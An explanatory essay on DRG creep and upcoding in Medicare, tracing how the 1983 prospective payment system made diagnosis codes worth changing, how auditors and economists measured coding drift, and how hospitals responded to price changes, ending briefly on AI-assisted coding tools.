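# DRG creep and upcoding in Medicare as a case study in gaming a proxy measure

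## How Medicare's payment rule made diagnosis codes worth changing

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program, chiefly for people over 65. Since October 1983 it has paid most hospitals a price fixed in advance for each inpatient stay, whatever the stay costs the hospital. Under this rule, called the prospective payment system (PPS), the price depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of hospital stays with similar diagnoses and expected costs. A computer program assigns the DRG based on diagnosis codes that the hospital itself submits. After 1983 the recorded mix of patients shifted toward higher-priced categories faster than Medicare's planners had allowed for. Some of the shift came from patients who needed more care. The part that came from coding alone is called DRG creep.

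### From reimbursed costs to a price list

Before PPS, hospitals filed yearly cost reports and Medicare reimbursed what they had reasonably spent on its patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988) explains that the more services a hospital gave, and the more those services cost, the more Medicare paid.

Medicare's spending on inpatient care grew from about $3 billion in 1967 to more than $33 billion in 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reported these figures in *Diagnosis Related Groups (DRGs) and the Medicare Program* (1983), three months before the prospective payment system (PPS) began. Part of the increase paid for new and better treatment, but hospitals had little reason to economize because Medicare reimbursed their costs. A chapter of the report, *DRG Payment and the Use of Medical Technology*, describes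 cost reimbursement as essentially a "no risk/no reward" system.

Several states had already tried paying hospitals by the day, and average stays in those states grew longer. A single price per stay removes the incentive to keep patients longer, but if every patient brings in the same amount, a hospital makes the most money by admitting the mildly ill and avoiding the rest. A price per stay therefore needs some measure of case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital treats and how costly they are to treat.

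Researchers at Yale University had already built a system for classifying patients, though for another purpose. According to Fischer (2008), in *Yale DRG*, the work began when physicians at the university's hospital asked Robert Fetter's group for a program of quality assurance and utilization review (checking whether patients receive appropriate amounts of care). Fetter, John Thompson and their colleagues searched more than a third of a million hospital records for groups of patients who used similar amounts of care, with length of stay as a proxy for resource use. Physicians then decided which groupings made clinical sense. Fetter, Shin and colleagues described 383 classes in *Case mix definition by diagnosis-related groups*. The version that Medicare adopted had 467, plus one for patients whose surgery was unrelated to their principal diagnosis.

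The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, used the classification to set prices. It matched a 20 percent sample of Medicare cases from 1981 to hospitals' cost reports and calculated a DRG weight for each category. The weight sets the category's price relative to the average stay, which has a weight of 1. There was little earlier experience with DRG payment. Before Congress voted for PPS in 1983, 26 hospitals in New Jersey had worked under DRG payment for two years, and even fewer in Maryland.

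The Office of Technology Assessment compared DRGs with the rival measures and judged them the best available. Some rivals measured how ill a patient was more accurately, but they relied on subjective ratings and needed data that most hospitals did not collect. DRGs needed only the discharge abstract, a summary of each stay that hospitals already prepared. This was a sound administrative reason to choose them, but it also meant that hospitals supplied the data that determined their own payments.

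### One stay, from chart to payment

In the 1980s, when a patient left the hospital, the attending physician filled in the front of the chart with the principal diagnosis (the condition responsible for the admission), any secondary diagnoses, and the procedures, and signed an attestation that the list was correct. The hospital's medical records staff then translated each entry into a code from ICD-9-CM, the edition of the International Classification of Diseases then in use. It had codes for roughly 10,000 diseases.

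The codes went on a claim to a fiscal intermediary, a local contractor that handled Medicare's payments. The contractor ran the claim through a program that checked for invalid codes and inconsistent data. A second program, GROUPER, used the codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status to assign a single DRG. A third, PRICER, calculated the payment, adjusting for local wages and similar factors. Reviewers could request the patient's chart later, but the payment was based on the codes.

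The National Center for Health Statistics had sponsored ICD-9-CM to automate the collection of disease statistics, where one doubtful code among millions made little difference. Under PPS, such a code could change a hospital's income, and diagnosis codes together governed about $27 billion a year in Medicare inpatient spending.

Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, give a simplified version of the payment formula:

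*payment = base payment × (1 + teaching adjustment) × (1 + low-income adjustment) × DRG weight*

Each hospital has its own base payment, in dollars. The two adjustments raise it for hospitals that train doctors and for those that treat an unusually large share of poor patients. Only the last term, the weight, depends on the patient's diagnosis. In 1990 the weights ran from 0.1186 for false labor to 13.4638 for a respiratory diagnosis with a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe), so the highest-weighted category paid over a hundred times as much as the lowest.

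Much of the trouble involved smaller differences in payment. Many conditions have a pair of DRGs, with a higher-paying top code for patients with a complication or comorbidity (CC) and a lower-paying bottom code for patients without one. A CC is a secondary diagnosis from a list fixed in advance. In 1987, these pairs made up 190 of the 473 DRGs and covered about 40 percent of Medicare admissions.

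Suppose an elderly patient comes in badly dehydrated. The stay falls under "nutritional and miscellaneous metabolic disorders", a pair that consists mainly of dehydration and fluid imbalances, according to a later inspection by the HHS Office of Inspector General. In 1988, the year Medicare stopped treating age over 69 as equivalent to a complication, the bottom code (DRG 297) had a weight of 0.5791 and the top code (DRG 296) a weight of 0.9259. The standard base payment for an urban hospital was $3,165. With no teaching or low-income adjustment, the arithmetic is:

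- without a CC: $3,165 × 0.5791 = about $1,833
- with a CC: $3,165 × 0.9259 = about $2,930

One secondary diagnosis raises Medicare's payment by nearly $1,100, or 60 percent, though the patient may have had the same treatment either way.

Congress let hospitals keep whatever was left of the payment after their costs, intending to reward efficiency. But a hospital could also increase that surplus by getting a higher payment. To gain $1,100 on the dehydrated patient by cutting costs alone, it would have to save three-fifths of the whole payment. Finding a CC in the chart would bring in the same amount. Recoding requires trained staff and software, and Dafny and Dranove report that consultants' annual fees could run into the millions. Those costs are spread over thousands of stays, however, which is one reason coding paid best when a hospital did it systematically.

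A hospital's case-mix index (CMI), the average DRG weight of its stays, reflects the effect of coding changes on the whole hospital. The average hospital had an index of 1.14 in 1987. If coders at a hospital with that index and 1,000 Medicare stays a year found a CC for 50 dehydrated patients previously in the bottom code, the index would rise to about 1.157 and annual Medicare revenue by roughly $55,000, or 1.5 percent. Medicare supplied only about a third of a typical hospital's income, so total revenue would rise by around half a percent. Typical operating margins in those years were below two percent.

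### The proxy and the thing it stood for

Medicare wanted to pay for the resources that each patient needed. It could not observe need directly, so it paid for coded complexity as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Coded complexity can differ from need because patients with the same diagnosis need different amounts of care, physicians leave things out of charts, and coders can read the same chart differently.

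None of this did much harm while the codes were used only for research. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for changing it. The measure may have been accurate before, but the reward gives people a reason to find ways of raising it without raising what it is supposed to measure.

Medicare calculated its first price weights from 1981 records, which hospitals had compiled when recording a complication earned them nothing extra. Physicians and coders probably noted serious complications more often than trivial ones at that time. If hospitals began to record the trivial ones too, Medicare would pay for those patients at a price calculated largely from sicker people. It would then overpay even if every code were accurate, at least until it recalculated the weights.

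Diagnosis coding was inconsistent before payment depended on it. In Institute of Medicine studies of hospital records from 1974 and 1977, specialists coded the charts a second time, and their diagnosis codes for Medicare patients matched the originals in only about 60 percent of cases. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many of these discrepancies disappear when detailed codes are grouped into broader DRGs, and cited a study that found 76.7 percent agreement at that level. It also expected accuracy to improve once money depended on it. This was reasonable, but better records and higher payments were likely to arrive together, and the case-mix index alone cannot separate them.

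### A prediction from 1981

In 1981, two years before Medicare adopted the system, the physician Donald Simborg published a case report of "DRG creep", which he presented as a new phenomenon that was "expected to occur". He defined it as "a deliberate and systematic shift in a hospital's reported case mix" to improve reimbursement (quoted in Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016, *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system*).

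Simborg described two mechanisms, more careful record-keeping and reordering diagnoses. According to Baker and Kronenfeld's *Medicaid prospective payment*, he argued that errors and omissions were so common that more meticulous records could substantially increase the number of patients with recorded complications. Under the original 383 categories, a hospital could also often move a patient with several conditions into a higher-priced DRG by listing the diagnoses in a different order, and a computer could search for the highest-paying order.

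By 1983 the designers had revised the DRGs so that the order of the secondary diagnoses no longer mattered and major surgery took precedence over other conditions in assigning the category. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that these changes reduced the opportunities for DRG creep without eliminating them. Its analysts expected hospitals to use computers to pick out uncomplicated cases for review, and they noted that some creep might already exist in New Jersey. They also doubted that another measure would have avoided the problem, since measures based on subjective ratings of severity looked even easier to inflate.

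In 1990, Baker and Kronenfeld judged that Simborg's prediction had proved correct for Medicare. The national case-mix index rose from 1.14 in fiscal year 1984 to about 1.21 in fiscal year 1986, though some of that rise came from real changes in the patients.

### Gaming, optimization and the words for them

By 1988 the Inspector General's staff had a list of practices to look for, under the heading "gaming". The crudest was to code a disease that the patient did not have, or one that the physician had not attested to. In a DRG pair, a single invented CC is enough to move the stay from the lower-paying DRG to the higher-paying one. A hospital could also change the order of the codes. The 1983 revision had not entirely prevented this, because the principal diagnosis was still the main factor in determining the DRG, and moving a secondary condition to first place could change it. A closely related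 practice was to choose a principal diagnosis other than the condition that had brought the patient in. A hospital could also choose a non-specific diagnosis where it paid more than the precise one.

The Inspector General's staff distinguished all of these from what they called "optimization". When a patient arrived with two conditions that could each properly count as the principal diagnosis, the coding rules let the hospital choose the one that paid more. This was legal, but it still raised Medicare's costs.

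Two of the Institute of Medicine studies give a rough idea of how often such a choice arose. The specialists who recoded the charts concluded that the correct diagnosis code was a matter of judgment in 4.6 percent of cases. But nobody had written those records with payment in mind, and the figure leaves out the much larger number of charts in which a true complication was missing from the codes.

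Writers have drawn the line between proper and improper coding in different places, often using the same terms. In 1988, the Inspector General used "DRG creep" to mean improper influence on coding to increase revenue, which excluded optimization and thorough record-keeping. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, used "upcoding" and "DRG creep" interchangeably for the part of the case mix index's rise that did not reflect more complex cases, including the part due to more complete coding. Anthun and colleagues report that Norway's health directorate defined DRG creep as more complete coding that raises the index, with no suggestion of wrongdoing.

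The meaning of "upcoding" has varied just as much. Dafny and Dranove apply the term to conduct ranging from careful documentation of every comorbidity, through liberal readings of the rules, to outright manipulation of the record. They count only intentional misstatement of the diagnosis as fraud. Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues, who reviewed earlier studies in *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* (September 2026), distinguish upcoding from DRG creep by intent. They define upcoding as the intentional assignment of cases to higher-paying categories for revenue, and DRG creep as a broader drift that may be unintentional and may reflect better documentation.

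These differences in definition can lead researchers who agree on the facts to opposite findings. For example, a hospital that trains its coders to record every genuine complication has produced no creep under the Inspector General's definition but a good deal under Norway's.

From here on, *DRG creep* means any rise in the case-mix index that comes from coding rather than from patients' needs. *Upcoding* means choosing codes because they move patients to higher-paying categories, whether or not the record supports the codes. *False coding* is upcoding that the patient's record or condition does not support. If a hospital starts recording the dehydrated patient's genuine complication because it is worth $1,100, that is upcoding but not false coding. If the complication never existed, it is also false coding. If the hospital records a genuine complication only because a new physician keeps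 better notes, the resulting rise in the index is DRG creep but involves no upcoding.

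## How much of the rise was real: rereading the records

Medicare's national case-mix index grew by about 3 percent a year between fiscal years 1984 and 1986. The HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that some of that growth may have had nothing to do with coding. Hospitals were moving simple cases to outpatient care, so the remaining inpatients were more complicated on average, and doctors had new and more intensive treatments for the diseases of old age. More thorough coding or false coding would also have raised the index. Researchers reread patients' medical records to separate these causes.

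### Measuring change against a fixed standard

In re-abstraction, independent coders read the medical record again and assign the codes afresh. To measure DRG creep this way, researchers sample charts from two years and have the coders apply one constant standard to both. They then calculate two case-mix indexes for each year, one from the hospitals' codes and one from the new codes, using the same DRG weights throughout. If the standard has not moved, a change in the reread index reflects a change in the patients or their treatment. A change in the gap between the reported and reread indexes reflects a change in the hospitals' coding:

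*reported change = change in the reread index + change in the gap*

In an invented example, hospitals report an index of 1.20 one year and 1.23 the next. Independent coders read the same charts and get 1.18 and 1.20. The reported index rose by 0.03 and the reread index by 0.02, so two-thirds of the rise is real. The other 0.01 comes from changes in coding, which widened the gap between the two indexes from 0.02 to 0.03. The hospitals were already overstating their index by 0.02 in the first year, but the method excludes this because a constant overstatement doesn't add to the rise.

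It is hard to hold independent coders to the same standard across years, because coding conventions change and the coders learn the new ones too. If they code later charts by the newer conventions, their case-mix index will rise along with the hospitals', and some of the creep will be counted as real change.

### Estimates for 1981 to 1988

*The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase* (Carter and Ginsburg, 1985) made the earliest estimate, without rereading charts. It compared Medicare bills from 1981 with those from fiscal year 1984, and also used a large file of hospital discharge abstracts covering the years between. The index had risen by 8.4 percent. The paper attributed 6.2 percentage points of this to changes in documentation and coding and 2.1 to changes in medical practice (the missing tenth is presumably rounding). The aging of Medicare's patients explained none of the rise.

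Three-quarters is a very large share for coding, but the starting point was 1981, when a recorded complication earned a hospital nothing extra. One would expect a burst of catching up once complications raised payment. Carter and Ginsburg did not settle whether this was a one-time adjustment or the start of continuing inflation.

In the next study, Carter, Newhouse and Relles re-abstracted a nationally representative sample of 7,887 charts to explain the rise between 1986 and 1987. They found that about two-thirds of it was real. Most of the remaining third came from generally more complete coding, and some came from changes to the GROUPER program, which can move a stay to another category even when its codes stay the same. Medicare had paid hospitals an additional $1 billion because of that year's rise, and the researchers judged that patients' greater complexity justified most of it.

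The sequel, *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1991), found that the index rose by about 3.3 percent between 1987 and 1988, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion, and that only half of the rise was real. Changes in coding and administrative practice therefore accounted for roughly $750 million, compared with about $330 million the year before. Measured against a consistent standard, hospitals' coding had changed, so the catching up was not over by 1985, or even by 1987. In 1988 Medicare also stopped counting age over 69 as a complication, which gave hospitals a new reason to find an actual complication in an elderly patient's chart.

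| Study | Period | Share of the rise judged real | Share from coding and administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Ginsburg | 1981 to 1984 | a quarter | three-quarters |
| Carter and colleagues (1990) | 1986 to 1987 | about two-thirds | about a third |
| Carter and colleagues (1991) | 1987 to 1988 | half | half |

These shares differ partly because they cover different periods. A comparison that starts in 1981 includes the initial burst of better record-keeping, which one that starts in 1986 misses. The "real" share also includes changes in treatment, not just sicker patients. If a hospital operates on people it would once have treated with drugs, its index truly rises because surgery uses more resources, even though the patients' needs may not have changed.

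### Counting errors: the stays of 1985

The HHS Office of Inspector General measured how often hospitals' codes put a stay in the wrong DRG. Its staff drew 7,050 charts from 239 hospitals, covering October 1984 to March 1985. Clerks taped over the hospital's codes, and a records technician then coded the stay from what the chart supported. Where the resulting DRG differed from the one Medicare had paid for, a physician reviewed the record without knowing the assigned codes. The coders were told to accept honest differences of judgment, so the error count is, if anything, too low.

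Reviewers found the wrong DRG in 20.8 percent of stays. Of these errors, 61.7 percent raised the hospital's payment, compared with the roughly half expected if errors were random. Earlier studies, from before Medicare paid by DRG, had found more errors but no reliable bias in either direction. Projected nationally, the overpayment came to $308 million a year.

Nearly half of the errors began when a physician listed a wrong diagnosis or procedure, or one the chart did not support. Another 27 percent came from listing correct diagnoses in the wrong order. For example, if a patient with chronic lung disease is admitted for acute bronchitis, the bronchitis should be listed first because it caused the admission. The stay then falls into a DRG with a weight of 0.7996. Listing the chronic disease first raises the weight to 1.0412, which added about $720 to the payment at the 1985 urban base rate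 of $2,972. The Inspector General's staff did not investigate why hospitals made such swaps, and a deliberate swap would look the same in the records as a mistake.

The overpayment can be put only at between 1 and 2 percent of payments, because the HHS Office of Inspector General's reports are inconsistent. The 1988 report gives 1.3 percent and the later ones give 1.9 percent, yet both give the dollar amount as $308 million. The lower percentage matches the sample, in which hospitals received $294,000 too much out of about $22 million. The higher one probably comes from the case-mix index. The technical volume of the office's *National DRG Validation Study Update* (1992) gives the 1985 correction as 0.0194 of an index point, which someone seems to have read as a percentage. The original report implies a correction of only 0.0158, from 1.0878 to 1.0720. And $308 million is only 1.1 percent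 of the $27 billion that Medicare spent under PPS that year.

### The stays of 1988

For the follow-up, the HHS Office of Inspector General sampled 2,680 stays from 1988 and obtained 2,451 of the charts. Coders from the American Medical Record Association, which certified medical records staff, reread them without seeing the hospitals' codes. This time 14.7 percent of stays were in the wrong DRG, and 50.7 percent of the errors favored the hospital, about what would be expected if errors were equally likely to go either way. The office reported this result under the heading "DRG creep eliminated".

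The fall in the error rate was real but smaller than it looks. The 1985 rate of 20.8 percent is weighted by the number of hospitals, which gives a great deal of influence to small hospitals, and these made the most errors. Weighted by stays, as the 1988 figure is, the 1985 rate was about 18.5 percent.

Although the errors split evenly overall, those made by doctors and billing departments tended to go in opposite directions. The HHS Office of Inspector General's technical volume sorts the 361 errors by where they arose. Physicians' wrong diagnoses and procedures caused 227 of them, of which 129 cost the hospital money and 98 earned it money. Diagnoses listed in the wrong order caused 96, of which 64 earned the hospital money and 32 cost it money. The remaining 38 were mostly mistranslated codes, split about evenly between the two directions.

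The Inspector General's staff inferred that signing an attestation had made physicians cautious, while billing departments, which were closer to the hospital's finances, behaved more aggressively. The inference about billing departments is easier to believe than the one about physicians, because a busy doctor who simply forgets to record a complication also costs the hospital money.

The errors also nearly canceled in dollars. The index was 1.3080 as billed and 1.3104 as reread, so hospitals had billed slightly too little, by a projected $69.8 million out of $52 billion. But the report also gives national totals of $2,657.8 million in overpayments and $2,588.0 million in underpayments, which imply a net *over*payment of the same size. The two totals were probably swapped, since a rise in the index on rereading can only mean underpayment. The breakdown by DRG also shows a net underpayment,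 with hospitals collecting more than $500 million too much in thirteen mostly surgical categories and about $587 million too little in all the others.

The estimated net underpayment of $69.8 million has a standard error of about $203 million, so the data are compatible with anything from an overpayment of some $330 million to an underpayment of some $470 million. "Eliminated" was a strong word for such an uncertain result. The sample does show that a clear imbalance in 1985 had become too small to detect by 1988, although overpayments and underpayments each still amounted to about 5 percent of spending.

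### How creep can be "eliminated" and still be half of the rise

For 1988, Carter and colleagues attributed half of the index's growth to coding and administrative changes, while the Inspector General reported that creep had disappeared. Both can be right, because fuller coding raises the index without breaking any rule. The Inspector General counted breaches of the coding rules in a single year, while Carter and colleagues measured change between two years against a fixed standard.

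If the hospital in the earlier example overlooks the dehydrated patient's real complication in 1987 and bills the bottom code, an auditor counts an error that cost the hospital nearly $1,100. If the hospital records the complication for an identical patient in 1988 and bills the top code, the auditor finds no error. The error rate has fallen while Medicare's payment has risen by 60 percent. A coder applying one standard to both charts would assign the top code each time and attribute the entire increase to coding, since the patient's condition was the same.

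Rule changes also add to the difference. In comments printed with the HHS Office of Inspector General's 1992 summary, the Health Care Financing Administration pointed to a finding from the 1987–88 study that almost a third of that year's rise came from coding changes that hospitals shared with the coders at SuperPRO, an independent review contractor. SuperPRO's coders earned nothing by choosing a higher-paying code, so they and the hospitals had probably both adapted to new rules and new readings of old ones. Auditors following the same conventions would have agreed with the hospitals on those stays. The agency reasonably objected to calling such shifts provider "errors" and wondered whether the finding was peculiar to 1988.

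If half of the rise was true and almost a third was shared with independent coders, a little over a sixth is left for everything else, including any widening gap between hospitals' coding and the independent coders'. A sixth of the 3.3 percent rise is about 0.007 on an index of 1.3, which is about the same as the standard error of the Inspector General's index comparison (0.0070). Even if all of that remainder had been false coding, it could easily have gone undetected in a sample of 2,451 charts.

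This evidence suggests that DRG creep in the 1980s was largely fuller coding. Carter and colleagues found this directly for 1986 to 1987, and the error rate fell while the case-mix index rose, which would be unlikely if hospitals were mainly inventing diagnoses. The 1985 audit is roughly consistent with this view. If hospitals' errors had netted out to about zero before PPS, as the older studies suggest, then improper coding had added between 1 and 2 percent to payments by early 1985. Carter and Ginsburg estimated 6.2 percent for all coding changes up to 1984, so perhaps a fifth to a third of the early creep came from improper coding.

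Hospitals may still have made the rest of the coding changes for the money. A patient's chart can show that a complication was genuine, but not why the hospital started recording it. Leemore Dafny later found evidence of upcoding after the 1988 change in prices.

### Charts written with payment in mind

Rereading has a larger limitation, because the coders check the codes against the chart, and the hospital writes the chart. Reviewers can catch a diagnosis that the rest of the record contradicts. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives the example of a patient discharged with a diagnosis of acute pancreatitis whose chart mentions neither pain nor pain medication and shows a normal level of amylase, an enzyme that doctors test for in that disease. But if a physician, at the hospital's urging, writes down a borderline condition that would have gone unmentioned a few years earlier, and the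 laboratory values barely support it, both an independent coder and an auditor will accept the diagnosis.

When comparing two years, the coder finds more complications in the later charts and records them as *true* change, which is worse than missing an error. To the extent that physicians had learned to document for payment, the two-thirds and the one-half in the table are too high.

One way around this is to use records made by someone with nothing to gain. Medicare began paying rehabilitation hospitals under a similar system in January 2002, and *Preliminary Analyses of Changes in Coding and Case Mix* (2004), by Grace Carter and Susan Paddock of RAND, looked for coding changes there. It compared rehabilitation stays from 1999 and 2002, and also examined records from the ordinary hospital stays that came just before them. The hospitals that wrote the records of those preceding stays had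 little reason to alter them because of a new rule for rehabilitation. If those records showed more patients on dialysis in 2002, rehabilitation hospitals were probably treating more dialysis patients. If they showed no increase but the rehabilitation hospitals reported dialysis for more of the same kind of patient, the coding had changed.

The earlier records predict a patient's condition in rehabilitation only imperfectly, so this estimate counts real changes that they miss as changes in coding. Carter and Paddock therefore paired it with another estimate that errs in the opposite direction, and took the truth to lie between the two. They also stressed that coding often changes "without dishonesty or gaming". Their method requires records from an earlier stay, but many patients admitted to an ordinary hospital come straight from home.

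## Whether payment drives the coding: price changes, ownership and the care given

Rereading charts does not show whether hospitals changed their coding for the money, so economists have studied what happens when prices change. If codes only describe patients, and the patients stay the same, a change in a code's price should not affect how often hospitals use it. If hospitals use the code more when Medicare pays more for it, some of them are choosing codes for the money. If those patients get the same care as before, the change is in the reporting.

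However, Medicare normally sets prices to follow costs. Each year it recalculates the DRG weights from what hospitals' patients cost, so a category whose patients become sicker also gets a higher weight. Prices and codes can therefore rise together even if hospitals aren't responding to price. A fair test of whether payment drives coding needs a price change unrelated to the patients.

### The 1988 change to DRG pairs

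Until 1988, the top code in a DRG pair covered every patient over 69, as well as younger patients with a complication. Analyses in 1987 showed that patients with complications had much higher charges, but that older patients cost little more than younger ones, most of whom were 65 to 69. Medicare removed the age criterion and recalculated the weights. Elderly patients without complications no longer lowered the average cost of the top codes, so payment for those codes rose by 11.3 percent on average, while payment for the bottom codes fell by 6.2 percent. Dafny and Dranove estimate that coding a complication became worth about $550 more per admission.

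Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this reform to test whether payment drives coding. The reform caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions, and Dafny followed a 20 percent sample of Medicare stays from 1985 to 1991.

The 1988 reform gave hospitals a new reason to record elderly patients' complications in every pair, so comparing the years before and after it could not isolate the effect of payment. But the payment gap between top and bottom codes widened more in some pairs than in others. Suppose it widened by $200 in one pair and $800 in another. If hospitals had only become more careful with elderly patients' charts, the share of patients in the top code should have changed by similar amounts in both. If that share rose by 2 percentage points in the first pair and 5 in the second, something that differed between the pairs must explain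 the extra 3 points, and the larger increase in the payment gap is the obvious candidate.

Dafny found that hospitals upcoded more in the pairs where the gap had widened more, and that they collected an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year in additional payments. That was less than 1 percent of the roughly $52 billion Medicare then paid for inpatient stays, but the pattern is hard to explain by anything other than price.

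The result is evidence of upcoding, though not necessarily of false coding. A hospital that tells its coders to search hardest for complications where they raise payment most will find more genuine ones there. The Inspector General's finding that coding errors in 1988 were about balanced is consistent with this, although that audit was too imprecise to rule out false coding on this scale.

### What happened to the patients

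Dafny also looked for changes in the intensity of care, measured by total costs, length of stay, surgical procedures and days in intensive care. Dafny found little sign that hospitals treated patients more intensively when the price for their diagnosis rose. Hospitals also did not admit more of these patients, although economists would strongly expect them to when each admission brings in a fixed price.

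Dafny's 2003 working paper reported that the finding on intensity did not hold for elective diagnoses, for which patients can usually schedule their admission in advance. Some of the extra payment for these patients may therefore have gone with extra treatment, so the test doesn't show that reporting accounts for the whole change. The abstract of the version published in 2005 no longer mentions this exception.

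*How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, describes strong evidence that hospitals spent the money from upcoding on care for patients in all DRGs. The patients whose codes brought in the money therefore did not especially benefit from it. Because the money went to care, upcoding was less wasteful than the dollar figures suggest, but it still sent money to the hospitals that changed their coding most, which were not necessarily those with the neediest patients.

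### For-profit hospitals and takeovers

For-profit hospitals responded much more strongly to the 1988 change than nonprofit or government hospitals did. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, found a similar difference in lung disease. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a stay in the "respiratory infections" category than for one in the pneumonia category, and it is often hard to tell the two conditions apart. Between 1989 and 1996, the best-paid code's share of all these stays rose by:

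- 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit
- 23 points at hospitals that remained for-profit
- 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership

It is hard to see why a change of owner would bring in so many more patients with serious lung infections, although patients at for-profit hospitals could in principle have become sicker faster. After 1996, use of the best-paid code fell significantly in response to lawsuits and bad publicity, neither of which should affect how ill people are. Some of the dropped codes may have been accurate, though, because a hospital that fears prosecution may also stop using codes that its charts support.

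Ownership alone did not explain upcoding, since nonprofit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones were almost as likely to upcode as their for-profit competitors. They may have needed the revenue to keep up or learned the practice from their neighbors.

Dafny and Dranove examined whether upcoding also spreads when hospitals replace their managers. They calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", which is how much its case-mix index would rise if it moved every patient in a bottom code to the matching top code. A hospital that could raise its index from 1.14 to 1.20 this way could increase its Medicare revenue by about 5 percent.

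Of 3,521 independent community hospitals in 1984, 725 had joined a hospital system by 1996. Most of those that joined for-profit systems kept their assets and hired a for-profit company to run the hospital. From 1989 to 1992, just after the reform, hospitals with more room to upcode were more likely to bring in for-profit managers. Those that did then upcoded more than similar hospitals that did not. One for-profit chain based its managers' bonuses on how often the hospital recorded complications.

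Room to upcode is an imperfect measure of missed opportunity, because a hospital whose patients really are uncomplicated also has a lot of it. A hospital with many unrecorded complications might also be badly run in other ways, and that alone could attract new managers. If so, room to upcode should also predict takeovers in other years and by nonprofit systems. Dafny and Dranove found no such link before 1988, none after 1992, when the federal government was cracking down on Medicare fraud, and none with nonprofit systems at any time.

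Upcoding can become more common even if no individual manager changes their behavior, because managers who forgo the extra payment are more likely to lose control of their hospitals to managers who will collect it.

### The cost of documenting a diagnosis

A hospital deciding whether to code a complication weighs the higher payment against the work of finding it and having a physician document it well enough to pass an audit. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, tried to separate the effect of payment from the effect of this work, using Medicare data from 2005 to 2009.

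In October 2007, Medicare tightened its criteria for complications. A chronic disease had often been enough to qualify, but the new rules generally required a new acute disease or an acute episode of a chronic one. Of the patients treated in 2006, 77.7 percent had a qualifying complication under the old criteria and 40.3 percent under the new. Before the reform, hospitals used top codes more when the price gap widened, much as Dafny had found. After the reform, they used them slightly less when the gap widened, though this result was only marginally significant.

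In a 2019 version of the paper, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that, before the reform, the share of top codes rose by only 0.6 percentage points when the gap between two DRG weights widened by a full unit, equal to the price of an average stay. They also point out that this does not show that hospitals were inventing diagnoses, because a hospital will put more effort into finding genuine complications when those complications bring higher payment.

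The researchers tested whether the burden of documentation affected coding by comparing hospitals that already had electronic medical records with those that did not. Electronic records make it easier to document a diagnosis in the detail the new rules required. After the reform, hospitals with electronic records increased their use of top codes by 2.0 percentage points relative to the others. Medical patients showed a relative increase of 2.67 points, while surgical patients showed a relative decrease of 1.87 points, which the researchers attribute to surgeons using the records less.

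In October 2008, Medicare began to penalize hospitals for certain preventable complications that patients acquired during their stay, such as urinary infections from catheters. Hospitals with electronic records then reported more of these complications relative to other hospitals, although doing so lowered their payments in the short run. Hospitals that used their records only to raise revenue would have reported fewer, which makes it less likely that the early buyers of electronic records were just the hospitals keenest on revenue.

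Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that after 2007 the cost of coding mattered more than the revenue from it. But their study covers only about two years after the reform, when hospitals were still learning the new rules, so the response to price might have returned later. Cheaper documentation can also raise Medicare's spending. If every hospital had behaved like the early adopters, the reform would have added about $1.03 billion a year, although its designers intended it to be budget neutral.

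The evidence from Norway that price influences coding is also weak. The state owns most Norwegian hospitals and has financed part of their budgets through DRGs since 1997. Anthun (2021), in *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals*, applied one fixed version of the grouping software to 11 million inpatient stays so that rule changes could not affect the results. Among patients in DRG pairs, the share coded as complicated rose from 27.9 percent in 1999 to 44.0 percent in 2006 and then leveled off.

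Price changes do not seem to explain much of that rise. An earlier study of Norwegian hospitals by Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen separated the effect of price differences between DRG pairs from the effect of price changes within a pair over time. Anthun reports that the effect within pairs was much smaller. Changes within a pair are the better test, because a pair with a large price gap may differ from others in many ways, including how often its patients have real complications.

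These results conflict with Dafny's less than they seem to. The 1988 reform was a large and sudden change in price, so hospitals had good reason to study it, but they may not adjust their coding every time a weight moves a little. Norwegian hospitals may also have gradually learned to record complications because they paid more, without looking closely at how much more each one paid.

### The rise after 2011

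Severity codes have continued to rise in the United States. Daniel Crespin and colleagues at RAND studied hospital stays for 239 conditions in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. According to Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?*, they found that stays coded at the highest severity rose by 41 percent between 2011 and 2019. They estimated that the rise would have been 13 percent if coding had not changed, after accounting for patients' ages, existing illnesses and lengths of stay, and for hospital characteristics. The difference was worth $14.6 billion to hospitals in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare and $5.8 billion from private insurers.

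Hospital stays coded at the highest severity rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *RAND Study Finds Evidence of Upcoding by Hospitals* (2025). Patient and hospital characteristics explained about a third of the increase, and Crespin and colleagues called the rest upcoding. That remainder includes fuller coding of genuine conditions, which they did not separate from fraud, and any worsening in patients' health that their data missed. The estimate could also be too low, because a patient's existing illnesses appear in the data only if someone coded them. In October 2015, halfway through the period, American hospitals also switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes.

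### The dispute over AI coding tools

Hospitals now use AI tools for much of the work of finding and documenting diagnoses. Some tools listen to conversations between doctors and patients and draft the notes. Others search the records for conditions the hospital could bill for. Even if prices haven't changed, finding another code now takes much less work.

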